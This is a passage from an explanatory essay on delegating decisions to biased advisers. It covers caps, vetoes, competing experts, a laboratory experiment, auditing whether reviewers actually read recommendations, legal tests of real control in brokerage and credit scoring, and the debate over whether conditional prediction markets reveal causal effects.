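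| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.70 | 0.0540 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.60 | 0.0747 | 0.083 |

The cap removes a fraction 4b/3 of the loss from delegation, so it helps most when the bias b is large. With the cap, the firm should stop delegating when the bias reaches 0.5 instead of 0.289.

The cap need not be exact. At b = 0.1, any cap above 0.8 improves on full delegation, but a cap below 0.8 does worse. The supplier may also limit orders. The loss of b² under full delegation assumes that the specialist can order as much as 1.1. If the supplier can fill no order above 1, the loss without the firm's cap is only 0.0093, and the firm's cap reduces it by less.

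A firm can get the same result from a veto if it picks the right fallback. Suppose the firm orders 0.9 instead of 0.5 when it refuses a proposal. It then accepts every proposal below 0.9, because the proposal is closer than 0.9 to the true need. It refuses every proposal above 0.9, because x averages at most about 0.95 in the cases where the specialist would want such an order, and 0.9 is then at least as close as the proposal. Hu and Lei credit Mylovanov (2008) with the general result that a veto does as well as the best delegation set when the principal can choose the fallback. The result does not cover a veto with an inherited fallback, such as last year's order.

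The right to decide can also depend on what the adviser reports. *Message-contingent delegation* (Krahmer, 2006) studies this arrangement. In the server example, the firm could let the specialist sign an order of up to 0.9 if he reports that x is below 0.8, and otherwise order 0.9 itself. This again produces the same orders as the cap. The firm would willingly order 0.9 after a high report, so it has to bind itself only for low reports.

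The adviser may even set the limit herself. In Foerster and Habermacher's model, an agent who can charge a fee restricts her own later discretion.

More elaborate rules do not always help. With squared losses, a constant bias and a known distribution that meets a regularity condition, the best rule, even among random ones, lets the agent choose freely within an interval. *Delegation without Priors* studies a principal who has no idea how likely each state is and wants to minimize her worst-case loss. Limits that she fixes in advance then do no better than full delegation. With a cap of 0.9, the specialist is still off by 0.1 whenever x is below 0.8, so the worst-case loss remains 0.01.

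Random limits can reduce the worst-case loss. At a bias of 0.5, the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 0.25. An alternative rule fixes the order at 0.25 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the specialist choose anything between 0.5 and 1. The fixed order is bad when x is high and the free choice is bad when x is low, so mixing them lowers the worst average loss to 0.1875. The optimal rule always offers one default action, always excludes a range just above it, and sometimes allows an interval beyond that gap, with boundaries drawn at random. The gap stops an agent in a low state from choosing an action slightly above the default, while an agent with a strong case can still choose one beyond the gap. The optimal rule lowers the worst-case loss to 0.166.

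The paper compares this to capital budgeting, where a project stays at its current size until it clears a hurdle and can then receive much more money. Whether the refinement is worthwhile for a principal depends on the bias. The formula in *Delegation without Priors* gives an improvement over full delegation of about 5% at a bias of 0.25 and about 0.01% at 0.1. A firm in the server specialist's position can ignore the refinement.

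### Competing proposals

When a principal who distrusts one adviser asks two, competition between them can make them less honest, as Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb show in *A delegation-based theory of expertise*. In their model, two experts each have a noisy estimate of the right action. They propose actions at the same time, and the principal must pick one proposal without amending it. Each expert cares about which action the principal takes, regardless of who proposed it.

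Suppose both specialists want 0.1 more than the firm does, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the firm expects both proposals to be too high, it should take the lower one. A specialist who knows this realizes that if he is chosen, his rival must have proposed more, so his own estimate is probably too low. He therefore raises his proposal in advance. A bidder at an auction faces the same problem in reverse, since winning suggests that he has overestimated the value of the prize.

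Each specialist ends up adding b + σ/√π to his estimate, where σ is the standard deviation of the error. Here that is 0.156, compared with 0.1 for the bias alone. But the firm takes the lower of two noisy proposals, which reduces the order by 0.056 on average. This offsets the amount each specialist adds beyond his bias, so the order is 0.1 too high on average, as it would be with one specialist.

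The second specialist still helps, because taking the lower proposal uses information from both. The variance of the error falls from σ² to (1 − 1/π)σ², a reduction of about a third. The firm's average loss falls from 0.0200 with one specialist to 0.0168 with two, even though both exaggerate and share a bias. A second, biased expert helps even when the first is unbiased. But if the two biases differ and are both large enough, the principal should simply delegate to the less biased expert.

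Ambrus and colleagues also find that two experts with the same bias are better than two with opposite biases of the same size. This contradicts the usual advice to hear from both sides, which other models support when the principal keeps the decision. A principal who can only pick a proposal usually picks the one from the expert who leans low, so she makes little use of what the other expert knows.

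A principal may also be able to blend proposals. If the firm in the example commits to ordering the average, each specialist does best to propose his own estimate plus 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.0150. But averaging doesn't work when the biases differ, because each specialist wants the average markup to equal his own bias. One keeps raising his proposal and the other keeps lowering his.

The model is special in that it treats every state from minus to plus infinity as equally likely and considers only equilibria in which each expert adds a constant to his estimate. Experts exaggerate more in a version of the model where those who aren't chosen don't care about the outcome, just as a car mechanic who loses a job doesn't usually care what his competitor repairs. Ambrus and colleagues point to evidence that financial analysts exaggerate their forecasts relative to what they know, which fits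 the theory but does not test it.

### What managers do in the laboratory

In theory, managers should use limits a great deal. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested this with the three projects and four states described earlier. Managers and workers earned the following points, with the manager's listed first.

| State | Probability | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q/3 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
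| 2 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 1 − q | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

Only the worker saw the state. The probability q that the manager and worker agreed on the best project was 0.75, 0.6 or 0.4. A manager who delegated could let the worker choose from all three projects or could first remove some of them. A manager who kept the decision received a message from the worker and then chose. The 466 subjects first played 20 rounds of each arrangement, changing pairs every round, and then managers could choose between delegating and keeping the decision.

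The first three rows below show the points a manager should expect if the worker always picks his own favourite from the allowed options. The other rows show what managers did.

| | q = 0.75 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected points: A, B or C allowed** | 72.5 | 60 | 43.3 |
| **Expected points: A or B allowed** | 67.5 | 70 | 73.3 |
| **Expected points: only A allowed** | 50 | 64 | 82.7 |
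| **Forced to delegate: allowed three projects** | 66% | 14% | 13% |
| **Forced to delegate: allowed two** | 29% | 64% | 45% |
| **Forced to delegate: allowed one** | 5% | 23% | 42% |
| **Free to choose: kept the decision** | 63% | 65% | 71% |
| **Free to choose: allowed three projects** | 29% | 3% | 1% |
| **Free to choose: allowed two** | 7% | 27% | 16% |
| **Free to choose: allowed one** | 1% | 4% | 13% |

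Managers who had to delegate set tighter limits as interests diverged, as the theory predicts. Their most common choice was the best one at alignment levels of 0.75 and 0.6, but at 0.4 many still allowed two projects when they should have allowed only A. The 66%, 14% and 13% who delegated fully could not keep the decision themselves. When managers could keep it, most did at every level of alignment, and full delegation was rare except at 0.75.

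The ability to set limits made managers more willing to delegate. In the second wave of sessions, they later had to either keep the decision or delegate without limits. Only 15% delegated at q = 0.6 and 6% at 0.4, compared with 35% and 29% when they could restrict the worker. Workers rarely retaliated for being restricted. In state 3, a worker limited to A and B could make both himself and the manager lose 10 points by choosing A, and did so in 3 to 10% of cases.

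Workers who sent messages were nearly always honest when interests agreed. In state 4 they nearly always lied. Most claimed that state 2 or 3 applied, or recommended B or C. They admitted the conflict or declined to give information in only 2%, 7% and 12% of cases at q = 0.75, 0.6 and 0.4. As q fell, managers' trust in the messages declined faster than workers' honesty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the state and the message fell from 0.74 to 0.70 to 0.67, while the association between the message and the manager's choice fell from 0.75 to 0.65 to 0.41.

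The form of the message made some difference. At q = 0.6, workers who could only make statements about the state told the truth in state 4 in 15.7% of cases, while those who could only make recommendations were open about the conflict in 2.5%. This may be because a recommendation feels less like a lie, but the same comparison at q = 0.4 was not statistically significant.

Messages can influence managers without raising their earnings. Managers earned significantly more under communication than under delegation only at q = 0.6. At q = 0.4, they earned less on average under either arrangement than they would have by ignoring the worker and always choosing A.

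Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof published this version of the paper in June 2026, but they ran the first wave of the experiment, with 230 subjects, in the summer of 2014. They did not pre-register the experiment, and argue that this matters less because they derived their hypotheses from a formal model. That is a fair defence of the main predictions, but a weaker defence of their later explanations for how workers and managers departed from those predictions. The first wave covered only the 0.75 and 0.6 levels and the second only 0.6 and 0.4, with different sets of messages, so comparisons across all three levels partly reflect differences between the waves. The tightening of limits also appears in comparisons within each wave, although the average number of allowed projects did not fall significantly between 0.6 and 0.4.

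### Why an unpredictable manager can do better

At q = 0.6, a manager who delegates can get at most 70 points, by ruling out C. This protects her in state 4, but she loses 90 points in state 3, where C is best for both her and the worker. If she allows C, she gains in state 3, but the worker also takes it in state 4. No fixed set of projects solves this, because a worker who knows the state always picks his favourite.

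A manager who keeps the decision can discourage the worker from abusing C by making it risky to ask for. Suppose she responds to a recommendation of C by choosing C with probability 7/11 and A otherwise. In state 4, where the worker would abuse C, asking for it then gives him an average of (7/11) × 120 + (4/11) × 10 = 80 points, the same as asking for the compromise, B. In state 3, where he has good reason to want C, he still prefers to ask for it, since that gives him 64 points on average and asking for B gives him only 10.

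In the equilibrium that Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof derive, the worker in state 4 asks for B six times out of eleven and for C the other five. These lies make the manager indifferent between A and C when she hears "C", so she is willing to randomise without having promised to. She earns 75.3 points on average. If she could commit to refusing C very slightly more often, the worker in state 4 would always ask for B, and the manager would earn about 80.7.

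In *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, an earlier account of the experiment, Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016) suggest that this may explain why managers hold on to decisions. The advantage of communication at q = 0.6 fits the idea, but managers who heard "C" at that level chose C 35% of the time, compared with 64% in equilibrium. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone randomised on purpose, because workers met a different manager each round, and a mixture of trusting and suspicious managers would be as unpredictable to them as a manager who tossed a coin.

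The same trick can restrain competing experts. Ambrus and colleagues find that when two experts have large and opposite biases, the principal gains by committing to choose the higher proposal occasionally. The expert who leans high normally wins only when his estimate is far too low, so he sets his proposal far above it to compensate. Once he might win with an ordinary estimate, he adds much less. The principal sometimes takes the worse proposal, but both proposals improve. With two equally biased experts and no large bonus for being chosen, she gains nothing from this commitment and should always take the lower proposal.

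## Checking whether the right to reject is used

A right to reject recommendations keeps the decision with the principal only if she can tell when to use it. A principal who signs every recommendation unread has delegated in practice, even if her contract gives her the final say.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over some of a company's decisions but limited control over its board. Top executives may dominate the board, but they often approve whatever projects the divisions send them.

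In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent looks for a project to propose, and the principal may investigate as well. If the principal learns what each project is worth, she chooses the one she likes best, whatever the agent has proposed. If she learns nothing, she accepts his proposal, because a project picked blindly could be much worse. In that case the agent has real authority, even though he has no formal authority.

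The principal has the right to overrule the agent in both cases, but she knows enough to want to only in the first. Real authority can therefore shift with her workload and deadlines while the contract stays the same. Aghion and Tirole show that she investigates less when the decision is more urgent. They also mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when they receive it.

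### What two rejections in 200 could mean

Suppose a firm received 200 recommendations from its specialist last year and rejected 2 of them. Perhaps the advice was excellent, and the firm read all 200 and found only 2 flaws. Or perhaps the firm read almost nothing. The number of rejections depends both on how many recommendations were flawed and on what share of those the firm caught, and many combinations give the same result. If the firm never rejects a sound recommendation, they include these:

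| Share of flawed recommendations caught | Flawed recommendations among the 200 | Flawed recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 20 | 18 |
| 2% | 100 | 98 |

The same ambiguity appears in Aghion and Tirole's model. The principal learns the facts with probability E, and the agent's favourite project is also hers with probability α, so she overrules a share E(1 − α) of his proposals. An override rate of 1% could mean that she always knows the facts and shares his favourite project 99% of the time, or that she knows the facts 10% of the time and shares his favourite 90% of the time.

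Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts overrulings must correct for self-censorship, because an agent may not propose a project he expects the principal to reject. The right to reject can therefore have an effect even when the override rate is zero, as the veto example in the last section showed.

### Planting flawed recommendations

The firm can measure its catch rate directly. Someone other than the reviewer writes 20 recommendations with known flaws, mixes them in with the real ones and counts how many the reviewer accepts. If the reviewer accepts 18, review catches 10% of flaws. The third row of the table then applies, and the firm can estimate from its 2 real rejections that about 20 of the 200 recommendations were flawed and that about 18 of those went through.

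Twenty flaws are enough to show that review is careless, but not to measure precisely how careless. A reviewer who catches half of all flaws on average would catch two or fewer out of 20 only about once in 5,000 tests. But catching two out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate of about 1% to 32%, so anywhere from 6 to about 160 of the 200 recommendations could be flawed.

The firm also needs to know how often the reviewer rejects sound recommendations, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20 flaws. The reviewer rejected 10% of the planted recommendations and 1% of the ordinary ones, which suggests that he reads at least some of the recommendations.

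The planted flaws should resemble those the adviser is likely to produce. For a server specialist on commission, that could be an order too large for the usage figures attached to it. The reviewer must be able to detect the flaw from the material he has. Otherwise, missing it shows only that he lacked information. The firm should spread the planted recommendations over the year, because a reviewer who knows when the test is will read more carefully then. Someone must also stop any that he accepts before the firm acts on them.

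### Comparing choices and results

Another check is whether the reports change what the firm does. Before opening each report, the firm writes down what it would choose without it. Suppose the specialist disagrees with this provisional choice in 50 of the 200 cases, and the firm rejects 2 of those 50 recommendations and changes its choice in the other 48. If they instead disagree only twice and the firm rejects both recommendations, the override rate is still 1%, but the firm has paid for 200 reports without changing any of its choices.

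A firm that gives way 48 times may have found the specialist's reasons convincing, or it may not have read them. The planted recommendations help show which. A firm that catches 18 of the 20 flaws is probably giving way because the reasons are good, but a firm that catches 2 is probably just deferring.

Recording provisional choices takes work, so the firm may prefer to record them only for a random sample of cases. A reviewer who knows that a report is coming may put little thought into his provisional choice. The firm can avoid this by deciding a few low-stakes cases without a report.

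The firm should also check whether its overrides improve results, which is easiest when the right answer later becomes clear. Suppose the specialist recommends a server order of 0.7, the firm orders 0.6, and the right amount turns out to be 0.63. The firm's squared error is 0.0009, compared with 0.0049 for the specialist's recommendation, so the override helped.

When the choice is between migrating and patching, the firm sees only the result of the option it took. It can't simply compare the cases where it overrode the specialist with those where it accepted the advice, because it may override mainly when a case already looks difficult. A fairer method is to toss a coin in some of the cases where the firm wants to override, and follow the specialist if it lands heads. This suits small decisions, because the firm will sometimes have to do what it believes is wrong, and frequent ones, because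 two overrides a year are far too few to learn from.

Aghion and Tirole suggest some less formal evidence, such as questionnaires, who benefits from the decisions, and whom people in the organisation try to win over.

### Advice and control in investment law

Investment law has to distinguish advising a client from managing the client's money. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments that the firm presents as suitable for the client or bases on the client's circumstances. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, states in its *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) that a recommendation can count as advice even if the client doesn't act on it. Portfolio management, in the MiFID definition that the trade news site LeapRate quotes, means managing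 portfolios under clients' mandates "on a discretionary client-by-client basis".

*Copy trading*, by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, applies this line to services that copy other people's trades into a client's account. If the service executes the trades automatically, it is portfolio management, even if the client decides how much to invest or how much he is prepared to lose, because those decisions only set limits on what he delegates. The FCA makes an exception where the client must act before a trade goes through. This test depends on formal authority, so a client who approves every trade without reading it would still seem to fall under the exception.

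American courts look further into what the client does when they decide churning claims. A broker churns a client's account by trading excessively in it to earn commissions, and the client must prove that the broker controlled the trading. Control is easy to prove with a discretionary account, where the broker can trade without asking. With a non-discretionary account, the client must approve every transaction, but a court can still infer control from the circumstances, as the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted in *Hotmar v. Lowell H. Listrom & Company, Inc* (1987). The SEC, the federal securities regulator, also recognises de facto control.

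O.J. Hotmar had approved every trade in his account. He often followed his broker's advice but sometimes rejected it and acted on his own evaluation. He had been heavily involved in the stock market for nearly 20 years and visited the broker almost daily. The court found no evidence that the broker had controlled the account.

FINRA (2021), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reached the opposite conclusion about a broker named Flower, finding that he had de facto control of five accounts whose average funded equity ranged from under $4,000 to about $70,000. He bought more than $5 million of securities in them, partly with borrowed money. The accounts were non-discretionary, but the customers consistently accepted his recommendations and never offered an investment idea of their own, and one told him that he should decide what to do.

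In *Mihara v. Dean Witter & Co* (1980), the Ninth Circuit finds such control where the client "routinely follows the recommendations of the broker". Read literally, that tests the override rate, so an expert client with an excellent broker could meet it. The other facts in the Hotmar and Flower cases are better evidence. Hotmar had views of his own to compare with the broker's, but Flower's customers apparently did not.

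Paul, Weiss (2002), a law firm's article on when brokers owe clients a higher duty of care, describes a narrower idea of control, in which the broker effectively takes over the account because the client is incapacitated or vulnerable. Control in this sense depends on whether the client was able to use the right to refuse, which is closer to what planted recommendations measure.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

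In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied a test of real authority to a forecast. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its contractual partners made the actual decisions.

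The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application if the score is too low. The EU court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

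The court wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it doesn't have the information. Under the ruling, an agency can produce such scores only if one of the GDPR's exceptions applies: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The court left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised it.

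The finding that banks almost always refuse low scorers is ambiguous for the same reason as a low override rate. Banks might examine every applicant thoroughly and find that people with low scores really are bad risks. A more direct test of whether banks draw strongly on the score would be to ask how many of the same applicants they would refuse without it. But an applicant needs an explanation of a bad score even if the bank is wise to rely on it, so the court had good reason not to require proof that banks had stopped using their own judgment.

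The bank also keeps some real authority, because it can choose the lowest score it will accept. Raising or lowering that threshold can change who gets a loan even if SCHUFA's scores stay the same.

### What the right is worth if accepting everything makes sense

A principal with a well-informed adviser may be right to accept everything, like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model or the firm with the division manager in the last section. But a principal who accepts everything has in effect delegated, and should therefore ask how large the adviser's bias is and whether limits would help.

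Aghion and Tirole's model also gives a value for the right to overrule. Let B be what the principal gains from her favourite project and e the probability that the agent learns the facts. On average, she gains αB from the agent's favourite. Leaving aside the cost of her own research, she earns

EB + (1 − E)eαB

if she keeps the right to decide, and

eαB + (1 − e)EB

if she gives it up. The second formula assumes that an uninformed agent adopts the project she suggests. If neither party changes how hard they investigate, keeping the right is worth the difference:

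E × e × (1 − α) × B.

The right therefore matters only when both parties know the facts and disagree.

For the firm with 200 recommendations, suppose B is 100 and a flawed recommendation is worth nothing. The specialist made a recommendation every time, so e is 1. With E at 0.1 and α at 0.9, the right to reject is worth 1 per recommendation, or 200 in total, which is what the firm gained from its two rejections. If the firm caught every flaw, the right would be worth 10 per recommendation, so thorough review is worthwhile if it costs less than 9 extra per recommendation. The right has no value in this calculation if the firm doesn't read the recommendations.

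Keeping the right to reject can even do harm, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate. Suppose E is 0.5, and the firm's favourite project gives the agent half as much benefit as his own favourite. If the firm keeps the right, learning the facts benefits him only in the half of cases where the firm doesn't know them. If he can decide for himself, he also gains half of the benefit in the other cases, so his expected gain rises from 0.5 to 0.75 of the full benefit.

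If the agent's probability of learning the facts is 0.9 times this share, it is 0.45 when the firm keeps the right to reject and 0.675 when the firm gives it up. With α at 0.9 and B at 100, the firm earns 70.25 by keeping the right and 77 by giving it up. Being able to overrule the agent is worth 2.25 to the firm, but he does less research as a result, which loses the firm 9.

Aghion and Tirole discuss one remedy, in which the principal builds a reputation for overruling only in important matters. Unlike a principal who approves recommendations unread, she knows when she disagrees and chooses to let small matters go. Planting some recommendations with trivial flaws and others with serious ones can show the difference, because a principal with this policy may accept the trivial flaws but should still catch the serious ones.

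The right to reject can also help a principal who cannot judge which project is best. In one of Aghion and Tirole's examples, the agent may propose any of three projects, one of which would harm the principal. If the agent can supply verifiable information, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful project. Similarly, a firm that cannot judge a migration plan can refuse to sign until it has seen a log showing that the specialist restored the old system from a backup. The firm can check that it enforces this condition by planting a plan with no log attached.

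## Deciding what the report must contain

A principal can use her right to reject only if the report gives her something to judge. How much it must contain depends on the decision. For some decisions, one probability is enough and asking for more wastes time.

### When one probability is enough

A woman is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She rates the nuisance of carrying it at 1 and the harm of getting wet at 5. If p is the probability of rain, the harm from leaving the umbrella at home is 5p on average, so she should carry it whenever p is above 0.2. Her neighbour, who has a job interview and rates the harm of getting wet at 20, should carry one whenever p is above 0.05. Both can use the same forecast, and the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about either of them.

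As with Brier's rain forecasts, calibration alone is not enough. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every day is calibrated, but the person using the forecast will carry the umbrella every day, at a cost of 1 per day. If the forecaster always knew whether it would rain, that person would carry it only on rainy days, and the average cost would fall to 0.3.

The umbrella decision is easy because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain and the walker knows how bad each result would be for her. She also knows all her options and has no information about the weather that the forecaster lacks. The firm that must migrate or patch its ageing computer system may have none of these advantages.

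### A probability for each option

The specialist who didn't know whether the firm would migrate or patch gave a forecast of 0.35, halfway between 0.6 for migrating and 0.1 for patching. If the two probabilities were swapped, his forecast would still be 0.35, but the firm should patch instead of migrating. Any two probabilities that add up to 0.7 give the same forecast, so the firm cannot use it to rank the options.

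A good track record would not reveal the problem. Suppose 200 firms are in this position, and 100 migrate and 100 patch. Of those that migrate, 60 succeed, and of those that patch, 10 succeed. A forecaster who gave each firm a 0.35 probability of success would be perfectly calibrated, because 70 of the 200 succeeded.

He could even improve his score without becoming more useful. If he learned each firm's decision before forecasting, he would say 0.6 for those migrating and 0.1 for those patching. His average score on the quadratic rule would rise from −0.23 to −0.17. But each firm would then get its forecast after choosing, and only for the option it had chosen.

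The firm should therefore ask for one conditional prediction per option before it decides. It also needs to define "if we migrate" carefully.

### What follows an action and what the action causes

Suppose the specialist hasn't examined this firm and relies on the records of 200 others. Half of those firms are strong, with capable technical staff, and half are weak. Strong firms usually migrate and weak firms usually patch.

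| | Migrated | Of these, succeeded | Patched | Of these, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 strong firms** | 90 | 72 | 10 | 9 |
| **100 weak firms** | 10 | 2 | 90 | 36 |
| **All 200 firms** | 100 | 74 | 100 | 45 |

Patching works better than migration for both kinds of firm. It succeeds 90% of the time at strong firms, compared with 80% for migration, and 40% of the time at weak firms, compared with 20%. Migration has the higher overall success rate, 74% compared with 45%, only because most of the firms that chose it were strong.

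If all 200 firms had to migrate, 80 strong firms and 20 weak ones would succeed, a success rate of 0.50. If they all had to patch, 90 strong firms and 40 weak ones would succeed, a rate of 0.65. A firm that doesn't know which kind it is should therefore patch.

In the usual notation, the observed rate is P(success | migrate), which is 0.74, and the imposed rate is P(success | do(migrate)), which is 0.50. The "do" means that someone imposes the action, regardless of what normally leads firms to choose it. A specialist who reports 0.74 and 0.45 is making honest, calibrated conditional predictions, and future firms' results would match them as long as firms kept choosing in the same way.

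More records that list only what each firm did and whether it succeeded would not help him, because even two million of them would still give 0.74 and 0.45. To get to 0.50 and 0.65, he has to know that strength affects both the choice and the result, and how each kind of firm fares under each option. A causal claim adds this knowledge to a conditional prediction.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives a medical example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D might reduce the risk of death a little.

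### The dispute over conditional markets

People disagree about whether betting markets can supply the causal figures. A prediction market trades contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. A conditional market refunds all bets unless some condition holds. *Conditional Markets*, an early set of slides by the economist Robin Hanson, uses the example of a government deciding whether to move troops. The government would open one market on the chance of war if the troops move and another on the chance of war if they don't, and compare the prices. Hanson calls his proposal to govern by such markets "futarchy".

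Dynomight objects that these prices show what tends to accompany a decision, which may differ from what the decision would cause. Suppose Tesla's board uses two markets on the share price to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they have heard a rumour that the board's chair hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumour would look true, and traders would expect her to damage the company in other ways. The price conditional on firing him could then be lower even though firing him would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, made the same general point earlier, using an election as its example.

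In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that this can happen, but says that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't include. He recommends following the prices automatically, or letting people who know what the decision-maker knows trade, and announcing clearly when the decision will be made. He also considers the problem rare, and supports this with diagrams that vary the correlation between a company's value with and without its chief executive. The diagrams show that many correlations do no harm, but not how often the harmful ones occur in practice. In the example above, the problem arose simply because the firms knew whether they were strong or weak, which is not unusual.

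Following the prices automatically doesn't always remove the bias. In Dynomight's best-known example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Traders can buy contracts on either coin. When trading ends, the organisers flip the coin whose contract has the higher price, pay a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin.

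A trader who expects the truth about coin B to come out before trading ends should pay well over 60 cents for it. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it and she will get a dollar. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back. The worse coin therefore has the higher price. Bolton Bailey ran this market on the betting site Manifold, and the price of coin B rose to about 90 cents.

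Traders learned what coin B was a day before the market closed, and its price then became accurate. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), attributes the bias to a sequence in which traders set prices, new information arrives, and then someone decides. He advises avoiding that sequence. A reader, So8res, replied to Dynomight that a bid that itself pushes coin B into first place reflects no information from anyone else, so nobody should make it unless they themselves believe coin B is better. Dynomight accepted this argument only for the last bidder before the market closes.

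In a harder version that Dynomight proposed, nobody knows when the last moment will be. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that traders learn the truth, so either is equally likely to come first. If the market closes first with coin B ahead, a contract on B is worth 0.59. If the truth comes first, the contract pays 1 with probability 0.59, and otherwise the trader gets a refund. The fair price x therefore satisfies

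½(0.59 − x) + ½ × 0.59(1 − x) = 0,

which gives about 0.74. Half the time, the organisers will flip coin B without knowing what it is. With these odds that costs only one percentage point, but the error can be larger. If coin B had only a 50% chance of being the always-heads coin, its price would be 0.67, which still beats the 0.60 for coin A.

Hanson agrees that the prices in this version are badly biased. He proposes holding a separate market just before each possible decision time, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. That way, the price for flipping B now doesn't depend on news that might arrive later.

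Dynomight also argues that no payout formula can make traders bid their true beliefs if the market refunds all bets when the price is below some threshold. Suppose two traders agree about every case in which the bets stand and disagree about the cases in which they don't. Both would pay the same price, even though they have different beliefs about what the action would do. Dynomight strengthened one assumption after a reader found a mistake in the proof. Another reader pointed out that someone comparing two markets needs only the right ranking, and the theorem does not rule that out.

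*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* claims that the bias can arise even when the prices decide everything and no outside news arrives. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that the market approves such things only when the economy is strong, they treat approval as a sign of a strong economy, so the price conditional on approval rises and the market approves a wasteful statue. The example shows how such a belief could sustain itself, but not how often traders would come to share one. The article's field evidence is an internal market at Ford, where traders were too optimistic about car features that the company might test on customers. A more ordinary explanation for that optimism is that Ford may have cancelled some of those markets.

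Random decisions can remove the bias, but only if the bets depend on them in the right way. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that an organisation would otherwise adopt. If 5% of the firms that wanted to migrate had to patch instead, the success rate among all patching firms would rise only from 45% to 47%, because most of them would still be weak firms that had chosen to patch. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the bets should count only the random rejections. In this example they should, because 85% of the firms forced to patch would succeed, compared with 74% of those that migrated, so the comparison would correctly favour patching.

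Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday* (2026), suggests a solution that doesn't require making decisions at random. In his example, growth would be three points higher under the Democrats than under the Republicans, whether or not someone strikes oil before the election. An oil strike would raise growth under either party and make a Republican win more likely, so conditional markets would show a gap of only 1.4 points. He proposes a second set of markets on what the first set's prices will be the day before the election. Everyone will know about the oil by then, so the predicted prices differ by the full three points.

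The same method works for the 200 firms if each firm's strength becomes public before it chooses. The price for migration would then be 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, which averages 0.50, and the price for patching would be 0.9 or 0.4, which averages 0.65. The method fails if the firm knows its strength but traders don't, and Alexander acknowledges that this kind of hidden information would remain a problem.

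*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the Manifold newsletter, takes a middle position. It accepts the coin result but treats the set-up as no less artificial than a gerrymandered election. It also describes a contest in which traders used conditional markets to choose moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat a single opponent four games to three. Random moves would win such a match half the time, so the result is little evidence of whether the markets work.

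Both sides accept that a conditional prediction can mislead when the decision depends on something the predictor doesn't know. The dispute is over how often that happens and whether better market rules can prevent it. A firm that hires a specialist has a simpler remedy, because it can word the question so that its choice reveals nothing. It can ask: "If we tossed a coin and it told us to migrate, how likely would we be to succeed?" The specialist must then ignore what a decision to migrate would normally suggest about the firm. (Whether his pay encourages an honest answer is a separate problem, especially when his answer determines what the firm does.)

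### Evidence as well as conclusions

Suppose the new platform can read the firm's old database only if both use the same date format. Each system is equally likely to use format 0 or format 1. One adviser has inspected the database and another has inspected the platform. The firm asks each for the probability that the formats differ.

Each adviser has to say 0.5 whichever format he found. Both are honest and calibrated, and a higher fee for accuracy would not improve their answers. The firm can average the two numbers or weight them by track record, but it always starts from 0.5 and 0.5, so the result is the same whether or not the formats match. If the advisers instead say "the database uses format 0" and "the platform uses format 1", the firm knows that the formats differ.

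The example depends on the two formats being exactly equally likely. If each system uses format 1 with probability 0.6, an adviser who finds format 0 will report a 0.6 probability that the formats differ, and one who finds format 1 will report 0.4. A firm that knew exactly how the advisers had reasoned could work out both formats from these numbers. But merely averaging them could still badly mislead the firm, because if both systems used format 0, both advisers would say that the formats probably differ.

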